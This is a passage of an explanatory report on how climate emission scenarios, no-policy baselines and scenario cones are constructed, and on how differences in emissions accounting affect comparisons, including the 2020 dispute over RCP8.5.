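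The same crisis led some countries to ease restrictions on coal-fired power plants, which tends to raise emissions. A modeller who classifies laws by motive would keep both kinds of response in a no-policy baseline. Another might classify them by effect, removing the measures that cut emissions and keeping those that raise them. The second baseline would be higher, though both modellers could truthfully say they had left out climate policy.

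Air-quality rules are difficult to classify too. If a city closes a coal plant to clean up its air, CO2 emissions fall. If the plant instead installs equipment that removes sulphur from its exhaust, CO2 emissions barely change, but the planet warms slightly because fewer sulphur particles are left to reflect sunlight. An air-quality rule can therefore change the temperature a scenario is labelled with, with almost no change in its CO2 emissions.

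*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), the design paper for the newest set of climate scenarios, includes air-pollution measures in every scenario. In the highest-emission scenarios, their strength depends on the assumed social and economic development. The IEA's Current Policies Scenario counts pollution controls, carbon markets and carbon taxes all as environmental legislation.

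### What the IEA means by "current policies"

The IEA's 2025 and 2026 outlooks include a Current Policies Scenario and a Stated Policies Scenario. The first covers policies already in place, with a cut-off of August 2026 in the latest edition. The second adds formal proposals and official strategies, after analysts judge whether money, infrastructure and markets would allow them. Neither assumes that countries meet their Paris pledges.

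The IEA left its Announced Pledges Scenario out of both editions. In 2025 many countries had yet to submit new targets, and in 2026 the agency concentrated on responses to the energy crisis. Other researchers still model pledges, but they must decide which ones to count. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a fast substitute for full climate models, uses pledges as they stood on 30 June 2026, in low and high versions, with and without the United States in the Paris Agreement.

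Freezing today's policies also requires a rule for what happens when a law reaches its end date. The IEA gives the example of Japan's efficiency standards, which target about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km for new cars by 2030. Its 2025 Current Policies Scenario keeps new cars at that level afterwards, while its Stated Policies Scenario keeps tightening the standard, to about 3 litres in 2050.

Under the 2026 definition, the Current Policies Scenario assumes "no further action" on time-limited policies once they expire. For a car standard, that could mean the same as in 2025, but for a subsidy with an end date, it could mean that payments stop. Climate Action Tracker also calls its band "current policies", but it holds each region's effort constant after 2030, which is closer to how the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario treats expiring laws.

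The two IEA scenarios also differ in more than policy. The Current Policies Scenario assumes that obstacles such as weak grids and lack of finance slow new technologies, and it tends to show them spreading more slowly than they have in recent years. It also keeps IEA estimates of consumer energy subsidies constant as a share of the fuel price, while the other scenarios gradually reduce them. The difference between 2.9°C and 2.5°C of warming in the 2025 edition therefore reflects the pace of technology as well as governments' unfinished plans.

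The Sustainability by Numbers newsletter article *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* calls the Current Policies Scenario "incredibly pessimistic" about the speed of change. The scenario is useful for studying what happens if obstacles to faster change persist, but less useful for estimating what existing laws will achieve, since clean technologies have recently been spreading faster than it assumes.

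The IEA stopped publishing the Current Policies Scenario in 2020 and revived it in 2025. The agency said the scenario was worth revisiting because the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed had passed. Carbon Brief's *IEA*, on the 2025 outlook, says the revival came after pressure from the Trump administration.

### Which reference scenario suits which question?

Grant and colleagues argue that the choice of reference scenario should depend on the decision it informs. They first consider a government whose target is fixed in law, such as the UK's goal of net zero emissions by 2050. It needs to find the best route to its target, so analysts should compare scenarios that all reach it. The reference is one of these, the "central mitigation scenario", which uses mid-range assumptions about technology and behaviour.

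A current-policies scenario can add a sense of scale here. If one route needs £20 billion more investment than another, that difference matters less when both need £200 billion more than under current policies. A no-policy baseline is inappropriate for this purpose, they say, because it describes a world that no longer exists and that policymakers are not considering returning to.

For a government deciding how ambitious its next target should be, Grant and colleagues recommend a "current-ambition" scenario based on its existing target, or a current-policies scenario if it has no long-term goal. Some countries define their targets as a percentage below a no-policy baseline, so they have to calculate one. Grant and colleagues would prefer these countries to stop defining targets this way, because nobody can check such a baseline against reality.

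They do consider a no-policy baseline essential for measuring what existing policies achieve. UNEP used one in 2019 to estimate that the policies then in force would cut CO2 emissions in 2030 by only about 4 billion tonnes. But they think the main comparison should be with a scenario that meets the temperature goals, because the remaining gap matters more than the progress so far. That is reasonable for deciding what to do next, but it doesn't show whether climate policy works.

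They also recommend no-policy baselines where climate policy might not last. That advice has become more relevant since they gave it in 2020. The IEA's *Context and scenario design*, part of its 2025 outlook, notes that the United States had cut support for wind, solar and electric vehicles.

### Why the 2026 climate scenarios have no no-policy baseline

The newest scenarios for climate models include a future in which governments abandon climate policy, but none of them is a no-policy baseline. Hausfather explains that all seven start from current policies and explore what happens if governments strengthen, keep or weaken them. The scenarios are part of the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), which climate modelling centres run together, and will feed into the next IPCC assessment. Their emissions data came out on 1 September 2026.

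The design makes a no-policy world hard to include. Climate models take a lot of computing time to run, so the set of scenarios has to be small, and Van Vuuren and colleagues required each one to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. A world without climate policy would have to diverge from the real one before existing policies began.

The modellers matched emissions to observations for 2023 and asked teams to stay close to recent trends until 2025, so the storylines take effect only in 2026. All seven scenarios therefore include whatever climate policy had achieved by then, and none represents a world that never had climate policy. In the previous generation of scenarios, the observed data ended in 2015.

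The Medium scenario takes over much of the baseline's role. It keeps the policies that governments were implementing in 2025 but leaves out pledges not backed by policies, so it does not meet countries' combined targets for 2030. Hausfather calculates that it leads to 2.9°C of warming in 2100, with a range of 2.2 to 3.9°C depending on how the climate responds. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe Medium as a benchmark for judging new policies and warn against treating it as the most likely future.

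The High scenario has emissions "as high as plausible" if governments roll back their policies. Its storyline is SSP3, regional rivalry, in which countries stop cooperating on the climate. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest how emissions could get that high: local opposition blocks wind farms, worries about jobs protect fossil fuel industries, and mineral shortages stop renewables from getting cheaper. They state that High is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

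The High scenario reaches 3.3°C of warming in 2100. The highest scenarios of the three previous generations reached 4.6, 4.9 and 4.6°C when Hausfather ran them through the same simple climate model, so the difference comes from emissions, not from changes in climate modelling. Hausfather writes that even a rollback of climate policy would not lead to the coal use in RCP8.5, partly because it would not undo the fall in solar costs since 2010. He attributes less than half of the gap between SSP5-8.5 and today's current-policy path to progress in cutting emissions.

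Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that emissions could end up outside their range, so High is not an upper limit. The IAM Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a note from the modellers' association, adds that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because of uncertainty about the climate. However, High requires more fossil fuel than all known reserves contain. Van Vuuren and colleagues defend this by pointing to the larger estimates of total resources. One of the works they cite is Rogner's 1997 paper, whose method Ritchie and Dowlatabadi criticised.

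The 0.4°C gap between the Medium and High scenarios reflects more than the effect of keeping today's climate policies. Medium uses the SSP2 storyline and comes from the IMAGE model, while High uses SSP3 and comes from GCAM, so population, income and the pace of technology also differ. A cleaner test would run one model twice with the same storyline, once with the 2025 laws and once without them. Even that would measure only what the laws do from 2026 onwards, because both runs would start with the cheap solar panels and existing wind farms that earlier policies helped to produce.

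## How do many scenarios become one cone?

A single model run gives one line on a chart. To make a cone, someone has to collect many runs, decide which to include and choose how much of their spread to shade. These choices can move the cone's edges a long way, even if the runs themselves don't change.

### Which runs get in

Before each assessment, the IPCC collects scenarios that modelling teams submit, and many charts draw on these collections. The IPCC sorts the scenarios into baselines and "mitigation" scenarios, which include explicit climate policy. It accepted 1,184 scenarios for its 2014 report, according to *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020). Some of the baselines left out even the policies already in force.

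Teams submit scenarios from their research projects. If several projects study the same question in the same few years, the collection will contain many variations on it, while futures that nobody had funding to study may be missing.

Scenarios are then vetted. Under criteria that the IAM Consortium published in 2026, a scenario fails if its CO2 from energy and industry differs from the historical record by more than 20% in 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2025. The rule makes sense for planning, because a model that starts from the wrong level will give a wrong estimate of how much work remains. But it also removes old baselines in which emissions grew much too fast by 2020 or 2025, so a cone made from the remaining scenarios starts close to observed emissions. Readers of that chart can't see how far off the discarded baselines were.

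Climate modellers use only a few of the remaining runs, called marker scenarios, each of which represents a whole family of scenarios with the same storyline. Using a single marker hides the variation within its family. For example, the SSP5 marker has the coal "renaissance" that Kriegler and colleagues describe, while GCAM's version of the same storyline has a weaker one.

Markers also tend to come from different models. Hausfather lists a different model for each of the seven scenarios in the newest set, so a band between any two markers reflects the choice of model as well as the storyline.

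### Where do the edges go?

In an invented example, ten runs without climate policy give these emissions for 2035, in billions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent: 52, 56, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66, 70 and 80. Real emissions turn out to be 57.

| What the chart-maker shades | Band | Where 57 falls |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest run to highest run | 52 to 80 | Inside |
| Middle 80% of runs | 56 to 70 | Inside, near the bottom |
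| Three markers (58, 63 and 70) | 58 to 70 | Just below |
| Three highest runs | 66 to 80 | Far below |

Each of these bands could truthfully carry the label "no climate policy".

The edges of a lowest-to-highest band depend on just two runs. If one team had not submitted the run that reaches 80, the top of the band would be 70. Percentile bands are less sensitive to outliers, but they depend on how many runs of each kind the collection contains. Some charts show both, with a dark band for the middle 60% of scenarios and a lighter one for the full range.

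### Why the spread isn't a probability

A band containing the middle 80% of runs shows where eight of the ten submitted runs fall. It doesn't follow that the band has an 80% chance of containing the truth.

Suppose that one team now submits five more versions of its 70-billion-tonne run, with small changes to the cost of nuclear power. The median of the collection, its "typical" baseline, rises from 62 to 66 billion tonnes, although nobody has learned anything about 2035.

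Real runs aren't independent either. Many use the same population and income projections, and several modelling groups based their fossil fuel supply estimates on Rogner's method. If a shared assumption is wrong, it skews many runs in the same direction, and their agreement makes the band look more certain than it is.

A range given in percentiles may describe only the spread among a set of studies. Hausfather's *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* reviewed recent estimates of warming under current policies. The median was 2.7°C, and the 5th to 95th percentiles ran from 2.3 to 3°C. These percentiles cover the studies' central estimates, so they measure how much researchers disagree. When Hausfather included each study's own uncertainty about emissions and the climate, the typical range widened to 1.9 to 3.7°C.

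The modellers behind the newest climate scenarios assign no probabilities to them. In its 2022 assessment, however, the IPCC judged that high-end scenarios had become "considerably less likely" since its previous report, though it could not rule them out.

Some charts show a band without probabilities alongside a label that gives them. Climate Action Tracker, for example, gives probabilities for its warming estimates, but these apply only "if the given emissions pathway is followed", and it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

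### Was RCP8.5 extreme or typical?

Part of the dispute over RCP8.5 is about where it ranks among baselines. According to Hausfather, climate scientists wanted to replace scenarios from the late 1990s after the IPCC's 2007 assessment, and needed the new ones by 2010. Researchers picked four from the work of integrated assessment modelling groups, to give warming effects of 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. They wanted a wide spread of outcomes, and the four did not have to be equally likely.

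RCP8.5's developers described it as a very high baseline, at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios in the literature. Other researchers found it much closer to the middle. Burgess and colleagues compared the four RCPs with the baselines in the IPCC's 2014 database and found that RCP8.5 was the closest to the median baseline's CO2 emissions. *Turn Down the Heat*, a 2013 World Bank report, put the average warming of recent business-as-usual scenarios close to that of RCP8.5. About 30% of those scenarios were warmer than RCP8.5, which would put it at roughly the 70th percentile.

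These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the developers ranked RCP8.5 among scenarios published before about 2011, while the IPCC's 2014 database was a later collection. Emissions from China and other fast-growing economies rose steeply during the 2000s, and modellers who updated their starting points would have included that rise.

Matching a baseline to the "closest" RCP is also imprecise because the RCPs are so far apart. The midpoint between 6.0 and 8.5 is 7.25, so a baseline at 7.3 counts as closest to RCP8.5 despite being well below it. Hausfather puts the median baseline of the time at about 7, which is slightly nearer to RCP6.0 and means around 4°C of warming, compared with about 4.5°C for RCP8.5.

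Some of the remaining difference may come from which gases are compared. RCP8.5 assumes considerably more methane and nitrous oxide than its successor, SSP5-8.5. A baseline with as much CO2 as RCP8.5 but less of these two gases can cause less warming, so it would rank higher on CO2 than on total warming effect.

Much of the climate literature then used RCP8.5 alongside a single low scenario. Burgess and colleagues cite the IPCC's 2019 report on oceans and ice, which focused on RCP2.6 and RCP8.5, and the 2018 US National Climate Assessment, which emphasised RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. Neither report called RCP8.5 business as usual, but both used it as the reference. When a chart shows only two lines, readers can easily take the upper one for the world without climate policy and the gap between them for the benefit of acting.

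### The UNFCCC's cone of November 2025

Stiell's letter to governments, UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025), contains a cone built from only three scenarios. The pledges beside it total 48.9 billion tonnes, 12% below 2019, which implies 2019 emissions of about 55.6 billion tonnes. The cone is 20 to 48% above that level, or about 67 to 82 billion tonnes.

According to a footnote, the cone covers the range of the "upper three SSP scenarios". Each of the five SSP storylines has its own no-policy baseline, and the cone includes only two of those baselines.

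| Storyline | What the cone includes |
|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Nothing |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Nothing |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Its baseline, SSP3-7.0 |
| SSP4, inequality | SSP4-6.0, which has moderate climate policy |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Its baseline, SSP5-8.5 |

UNFCCC's *Approach and methods for estimating emission levels*, the technical document for the synthesis, explains in detail how the secretariat added up the pledges, but not why it chose these three scenarios. They come from the short list that climate modellers had already used. The next one down on that list, SSP2-4.5, would have been a poor choice. Its emissions are about as high as researchers now expect under current policies, so it is not a no-policy baseline. But the list omits the baselines of SSP1 and SSP2, which the modelling groups had calculated along with the others.

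Adding the missing baselines would not raise the top of the cone, because SSP5-8.5 is the highest baseline. The SSP4 baseline would not lower the bottom either, since it has less climate policy than SSP4-6.0. The SSP1 baseline is the most likely to lower it, because SSP1 has low energy use. Hausfather, Peters and Forster point out in *On the death of RCP8.5* that CO2 emissions in some baselines are as low as in RCP4.5.

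If the lowest missing baseline put 2035 emissions 8% above 2019 levels, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cone would run from 8% to 48% above 2019. The gap between the bottom of the cone and the top of the pledge band, which is 7% below 2019, would then shrink from 27 percentage points to 15.

The two baselines in the cone are on the high side. In a simple climate model, they lead to 3.7°C and about 4.6°C of warming by 2100, while the baselines in the IPCC's 2022 database average about 3.5°C.

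The letter's description of the cone is also slightly off. Stiell calls it the increase projected "before the adoption of the Paris Agreement" in December 2015, but modellers finished the SSP scenarios between 2015 and 2017. The cone shows what their models projected with little or no climate policy, which isn't the same as what analysts expected just before the agreement.

### Why the pledge band isn't a forecast

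The secretariat calculated the lower band in the letter by adding up countries' targets and assuming that all of them are met. It did not estimate how likely that is.

By 9 November 2025, 113 countries, responsible for 69% of 2019 emissions, had submitted new pledges. Less than two weeks earlier, with only 64 pledges covering about 30% of emissions, the secretariat had warned in UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) against drawing wide-ranging global conclusions. The secretariat also had to fill gaps. For countries without a 2035 target, it assumed either that emissions stay constant after the last target or that they move towards the country's long-term goal. For shipping, it assumed that the industry follows its UN regulator's strategy and reaches net zero by about 2050.

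Some pledges also contain their own baselines. When a country promises to cut emissions by a percentage below business as usual, the secretariat subtracts that percentage from the country's own business-as-usual figure. If that figure is too high, the pledge band is too high as well. Targets for emissions per unit of GDP have a similar weakness, because the secretariat has to multiply them by projected GDP.

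Countries can also abandon their pledges. Climate Action Tracker (2025) stopped counting the US targets because of the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, and this largely explains why its warming estimate for pledges and long-term targets rose from 2.1 to 2.2°C.

### Where does 4.1 to 4.8°C come from?

The scenarios behind the no-policy band in the Our World in Data chart are harder to identify. The band's label doesn't list them, and the current method of Climate Action Tracker, the source of the data, doesn't include a no-policy baseline.

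The Our World in Data band probably comes from baselines that modellers produced in the early 2010s, with a narrower selection than the IPCC's. In its 2014 assessment, the IPCC gave a range of 3.7 to 4.8°C in 2100 for scenarios without additional efforts to cut emissions. The Our World in Data band runs from 4.1 to 4.8°C, so the upper ends match. *Turn Down the Heat*, whose average is close to RCP8.5, dates from the same period, and Climate Analytics, one of the two organisations behind Climate Action Tracker, worked on it. This is an inference from matching dates and figures, which don't show which model runs or percentiles set the band's edges.

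The baselines in the IPCC's 2022 database are cooler. Hausfather and colleagues put their average at about 3.5°C, which is 0.6°C below the bottom of the Our World in Data band, and consider it "a much more justifiable counterfactual" than RCP8.5. A current-policies world at 2.8°C has avoided about 0.7°C of warming relative to this average, compared with 1.3 to 2°C relative to the band.

Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that the lower average slightly underestimates what researchers would have projected in 2011, because the 2022 database includes some of the fall in clean energy costs since then. Correcting such a small error would narrow the difference between 3.5°C and the older band but probably not close it.

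### Baselines inside the current-policies band

The line below the cone also includes some business-as-usual assumptions. For some of the countries it doesn't study, Climate Action Tracker takes business-as-usual paths from a data set called PRIMAP and uses the same paths in all of its scenarios. The analysts justify this by arguing that these countries emit so little that any cuts would hardly change the global total.

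The analysts also use a global baseline for deforestation, which is the median of the no-policy land-use paths from LIMITS, a modelling project that published its results in 2013. They divide this baseline among countries and then subtract the cuts that individual countries have proposed. A current-policies line from 2026 therefore contains a forest baseline more than a decade old.

The extension to 2100 keeps each region at its rank within a collection of published scenarios. It uses runs covering all sectors and gases from eight models in the IPCC's 2022 database. The analysts drop runs with missing regions or incomplete data. They used a different method before October 2022, so the Our World in Data chart, which uses data from April 2022, reflects the earlier method.

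The rule treats a region's rank as a measure of effort, so the result depends on which scenarios are in the collection. Suppose the collection has ten scenarios for a region, and the region's projected emissions in 2030 match the seventh lowest. The rule then sets its 2100 emissions to the seventh-lowest value for that year. Now suppose researchers add five scenarios in which governments wait until 2030 and then cut emissions to almost nothing. All five are above the region in 2030, so it is still seventh lowest, now out of fifteen. By 2100 the five are the lowest, so the seventh-lowest value is the one that used to be second lowest. The region's projected emissions fall sharply, although its policies have not changed.

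Climate Action Tracker excludes scenarios with changing policy assumptions, which should remove most cases of this kind. The result still depends on the choice of scenario collection and on the assumption that effort stays constant. In 2015, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made a projection in which effort faded after 2030. Climate Action Tracker named this as a difference from its own projection, which continued the effort of 2020 to 2030 for the rest of the century.

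Rounding can make small adjustments look larger. In 2025 the current-policies headline figure fell from 2.69 to 2.64°C, mostly because of the new method for China, but rounding to one decimal place makes this a drop from 2.7 to 2.6°C.

The published figure also combines two paths. Climate Action Tracker calculates a low and a high version of current policies, and its 2.7°C figure for 2026 is the median of the climate model results for both versions combined.

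### Cones that do carry probabilities

Some researchers have tried to estimate the probabilities of different emissions levels. They assign a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as economic growth, and run a model many times with values drawn from those distributions, instead of collecting finished scenarios. If the model and the distributions are right, emissions have a 90% probability of falling inside a band that contains 90% of the runs.

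In 2009 Andrei Sokolov and colleagues at MIT applied this method to a world without climate policy, varying the drivers of emissions and the response of the climate together. Hausfather cites their work as an example of the then-common view that business as usual would lead to 4 or 5°C of warming by 2100. The MIT team's probabilities depended on the range of technology and growth that seemed reasonable in the late 2000s, before solar power became cheap.

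In a 2017 study, which Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery updated in 2021, Raftery and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each country's record of population, income and CO2 per dollar of output, and used it to simulate many possible futures. Burgess and colleagues cite the 2017 study in support of a baseline of about 3°C. But the forecast extends trends that climate policy has already affected, so it is not a no-policy baseline.

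In 2022, Vivek Srikrishnan and colleagues took a middle course by calibrating a simple model to both more than a century of data and experts' expectations. Their projections largely agree with estimates for current policies. Their "baseline" also includes existing policies.

Surveys are another way to get probabilities. Hausfather cites one from 2024 in which 58% of the IPCC authors who responded saw at least an even chance of 3°C or more of warming by 2100. Many evidently expect more than the 2.7°C median in his review of current-policies studies. Survey answers reflect doubts that the models leave out, such as whether governments will keep their policies, but they don't separate those doubts from pessimism.

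These probabilities are less trustworthy than a weather forecaster's. Forecasters can assume that the same process produces past and future weather, as Venmans and Carr (2022) explain, so past records give reliable estimates of both the average and the spread. They can also check thousands of forecasts against what happened. But 21st-century emissions will happen only once, and they depend partly on decisions people make after reading the projections.

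The width of a probability band therefore depends heavily on judgement. Suppose emissions start at 37 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025 and grow at a constant rate until 2100, with 0.8% a year as the central estimate. One team assumes the growth rate is normally distributed and sets its standard deviation (a measure of spread) at 0.5 percentage points. Its 90% band for 2100 runs from 36 to 125 billion tonnes. Another team sets the standard deviation at 0.25 points and gets a band from 50 to 92 billion.

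## Which emissions does the chart count?

The worked examples so far start from 37 billion tonnes a year in 2025, while UNEP's figure for the same year is 58.4 billion. Both are sensible global totals, but the first is a rounded figure for CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, and the second also includes deforestation, methane and several other gases. Plotting a line for one on a cone made for the other creates a gap of about 20 billion tonnes that has nothing to do with climate policy.

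### Four counts, each inside the next

The narrowest count is energy CO2, which comes from burning coal, oil and gas. Fossil CO2 adds emissions from industrial processes, especially cement production, where heated limestone gives off CO2 whatever fuel is used. The next count adds land-use CO2 from clearing forests and draining peat, minus what regrowing forests take up. Total greenhouse gas emissions also include methane, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases such as refrigerants.

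The Global Carbon Project, a research network that publishes a yearly account of the world's CO2, covers the first three. Its latest edition came out in November 2026, and its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives the main findings. The all-gas figure is UNEP's, from the 2026 summary that Desdemona Despair reposted.

| Count | 2025, billion tonnes | Uncertainty | Latest trend |
|---|---|---|---|
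| Energy CO2 | About 37 | About 5% | In 2026, oil down 1.9%, gas down 0.3%, coal up 0.6% |
| Fossil CO2 | 38.4 | ±1.8 | Up 1.2% in 2025, down 0.4% in 2026 |
| Fossil and land-use CO2 | 42.8 | ±3.2 | Up 0.3% a year over 2016–25, to 43.3 in 2026 |
| Total greenhouse gases | 58.4 | Other data sets give 55 to 60.6 | Slightly down in 2025 |

The 2026 figures are projections, and the fossil CO2 projection ranges from −1.5% to +0.6%. The ± figures are one standard deviation, so the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within the ± range. The energy figure is a rough estimate made by subtracting about 1.5 billion tonnes for cement, and smaller amounts for other processes, from fossil CO2.

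Land use accounts for only about a tenth of the CO2 but most of the uncertainty. The estimate for 2025 is 4.4 billion tonnes, plus or minus 2.6 billion. Governments and companies keep records of how much fuel they sell, but nobody meters the carbon that forests release and absorb. Researchers instead estimate land-use emissions with bookkeeping models, which track the carbon that land loses when people clear it and regains when trees grow back.

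Land use also swings from year to year, so it can reverse the direction of a total:

| Year | Fossil CO2 | Wider count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up 0.5 to 1.1%, depending on the data set | Total greenhouse gases up 2.3% |
| 2025 | Up 1.2% | Total greenhouse gases slightly down |
| 2026 (projected) | Down 0.4% | Fossil and land-use CO2 up 1.2% |

Fossil CO2 caused only 36% of the rise in greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, according to *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”*, a summary of the UNEP report by the campaign group Japan Beyond Coal. In 2025, a drop in land-use emissions offset the growth in fossil CO2. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) described global emissions as flat that year, which was correct for all gases combined. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) warned against declaring victory, because fossil CO2 was still rising and the land-use figures are highly uncertain.

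In 2026 the effect is reversed. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in total CO2 entirely to land use, mainly peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia during a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that dries out the region. If land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, total CO2 would have fallen to about 42.6 billion tonnes.

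Data sets differ even for the same year and the same gases. EDGAR, the EU's emissions database, shows 2025 emissions of 55 billion tonnes including land use, up 0.9%, and 54.1 billion without it, according to Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). Climate TRACE, an independent monitoring group, has 60.6 billion tonnes, up 0.5%, according to Down To Earth's *GHG emissions reached all-time high in 2025*. Both show a rise in 2025, while UNEP shows a slight fall.

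EDGAR's figures imply only 0.9 billion tonnes from land use. Replacing that with the Global Carbon Project's 4.4 billion raises EDGAR's total to 58.5 billion, almost the same as UNEP's. This suggests that most of the gap between EDGAR and UNEP comes from how they account for land.

### What the main charts include

| Chart or scenario set | Gases | Land use | International shipping and aviation |
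|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, whose data Our World in Data uses | All | Yes | Yes |
| UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* | All | Yes | Yes |
| The UNFCCC's cone and pledge total | All | Yes | Yes |
| RCP and SSP scenarios | All, listed separately | Yes, listed separately | Yes |
| Global Carbon Project | CO2 | Both with and without | Yes |
| IEA scenarios | CO2 from energy, often with industrial processes | No | Yes |

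UNEP's "all gases" total leaves out certain sources, including some fires, that would add about 1.8 billion tonnes a year. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, a reprint in the Vietnamese environmental magazine Tạp chí Môi trường, includes UNEP's 2025 note on scope.

Emissions from international flights and shipping have to be added separately because no country's total includes them. They make up about 3% of fossil CO2, so a chart that only adds up national figures is a little over a billion tonnes a year too low.

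The rate for converting methane into CO2 equivalent matters about as much. The IPCC has revised it several times as the science developed. Its 2007 assessment counted a tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of CO2 over a hundred years, and the next one counted it as 28. Climate TRACE puts methane emissions in 2025 at 413 million tonnes, so using 28 instead of 25 adds 1.2 billion tonnes to the total with no change in actual emissions. A cone and a line that use different rates therefore can't be compared directly, even if both cover "all greenhouse gases".

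### Putting an energy line on a wider cone

The IEA's scenarios leave out land use, and its CO2 figures also leave out methane and the other gases. Chart makers may still use the IEA for the "real" line because it publishes both recent data and projections. On an all-gas chart, an energy CO2 line of about 37 billion tonnes in 2025 would sit far below any cone and far below the observed all-gas total.

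Most people would notice that, but the problem is easier to miss when the chart shows both as percentages of their 2019 level. They then start from the same point, but the comparison assumes that methane and deforestation change at the same rate as fuel use. That assumption can be very wrong. In 2025, fossil CO2 and total greenhouse gases moved in opposite directions.

A smaller mismatch arises when the line covers only energy and the scenarios cover energy and industry. The line then starts about 2 billion tonnes too low. In the Kaya example, two quite different sets of growth assumptions were only 3 billion tonnes apart after ten years, so the gap from leaving out cement could be mistaken for a large part of a decade's progress.

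The best remedy is to redraw the cone to cover the same emissions as the observed line. Scenario databases list CO2 from energy, industry and land use separately, so an analyst with energy-only data can usually extract energy CO2 from the scenarios. If the scenarios give only a combined figure for energy and industry, the analyst has to add industrial process emissions to the observed line.

The cement in old concrete slowly reabsorbs CO2 from the air. The Global Carbon Project subtracts this uptake, roughly 0.7 billion tonnes a year, from its fossil total, but scenario models generally don't. The size of the uptake is uncertain. According to Carbon Brief, the project's fossil CO2 figures for past years are now about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher, mainly because of a lower estimate of the uptake.

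An analyst can also add emissions from industry and land use to the IEA's line. But the IEA doesn't project land use, so the analyst has to make an assumption about its future, and that assumption can decide the result.

### The 2020 dispute over RCP8.5

In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters published a comment in *Nature* arguing that RCP8.5 was misleading as "business as usual". Their chart counted only fossil CO2 and showed the IEA's projections well below the SSP version of RCP8.5. That August, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied in *PNAS* that RCP8.5 had tracked reality closely. They counted both fossil and land-use CO2, added up since 2005, when the RCP projections begin. On that measure, RCP8.5 was within 1% of observed emissions.

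Schwalm and his co-authors also compared the RCPs with projected emissions. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian climate research centre that reviewed the exchange, they took two IEA scenarios, one for current and one for stated policies, and added emissions from industry and land use. By 2030 RCP8.5 was the closest match to both totals. By 2050 the totals lay between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. Schwalm's team still preferred RCP8.5 for 2050, partly because the IEA's figures leave out CO2 that warming itself might release, for example from thawing soils.

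They drew a strong conclusion about policy from the match, arguing that describing those 15 years with any other scenario "assumes a level of mitigation that did not occur". The quote appears in *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, from Woodwell Climate Research Center, where Schwalm and Duffy worked.

Hausfather and Peters answered that RCP8.5 got the total right only because its fossil emissions were too high and its land-use emissions too low, and the two errors cancelled out. They also objected that Schwalm and his co-authors had assumed in their projections that land-use emissions would rise, while the RCPs and SSPs have them falling. In Hausfather and Peters's calculation, both IEA scenarios were closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5 in 2030 and 2050.

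In invented round numbers, the cancelling looks like this:

| Billion tonnes of CO2 a year | Observed | Scenario | Error in scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2 | 36 | 39 | 8% too high |
| Land-use CO2 | 4 | 1 | 75% too low |
| **Total** | **40** | **40** | **None** |

The two totals don't stay matched. Suppose land-use emissions stay constant in both columns, while fossil CO2 grows by 2% a year in the scenario and 0.5% in reality. After 15 years, the scenario's total is 53.5 billion tonnes and the real total is 42.8 billion. An error in land-use emissions can hide an error of only a few billion tonnes in fossil CO2, and RCP8.5's huge growth comes from fossil CO2.

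Schwalm and his co-authors replied that the amount of CO2 in the atmosphere is what matters, and that RCP8.5 was also the closest match to it. They added that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected to.

The first point is right as far as warming goes. A tonne of CO2 from a burning forest warms the planet as much as a tonne from a power station, so an engineer who wants to know how hot 2040 could be should look at total emissions. The choice of scenario makes little difference by then, though. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, the temperatures projected under different scenarios don't diverge much until around the middle of the century.

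But the argument doesn't support the claim about mitigation. If fossil CO2 was lower than in RCP8.5 and land-use CO2 was higher, something had slowed the growth of fossil fuel use, possibly including climate policy. Comparing only total CO2 emissions hides this slowdown. Concentrations are an even more indirect test because they also depend on how much CO2 the oceans and forests absorb.

Adding up emissions since 2005 also makes the test less sensitive. In the Kaya example, the two paths' cumulative totals differ by only 4% after ten years. The Woodwell Climate Research Center states that keeping pandemic restrictions in place to the end of 2020 would probably have cut the cumulative total by less than 1%. The paper uses this to reassure readers that the match was robust, but it also means the measure would barely change in response to one of the largest shocks to energy use in modern history.

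Revised estimates soon cast doubt on the claim that land-use emissions had not peaked. In late 2021 the Global Carbon Project used satellite data to update its figures. According to Lavery, in *Greenhouse gas emissions were mostly flat in last decade*, a news item for combustion engineers, the revision lowered land-use emissions for 2010 to 2020 by 25% on average and turned a 35% rise since 2000 into a 35% fall. Lavery adds that the new estimates left out forest degradation and might not have fully captured the recent rise in Brazilian deforestation. Later editions of the estimates still show a downward trend, with land-use emissions averaging 4.9 billion tonnes a year over 2016–25, about 21% less than in the decade before.

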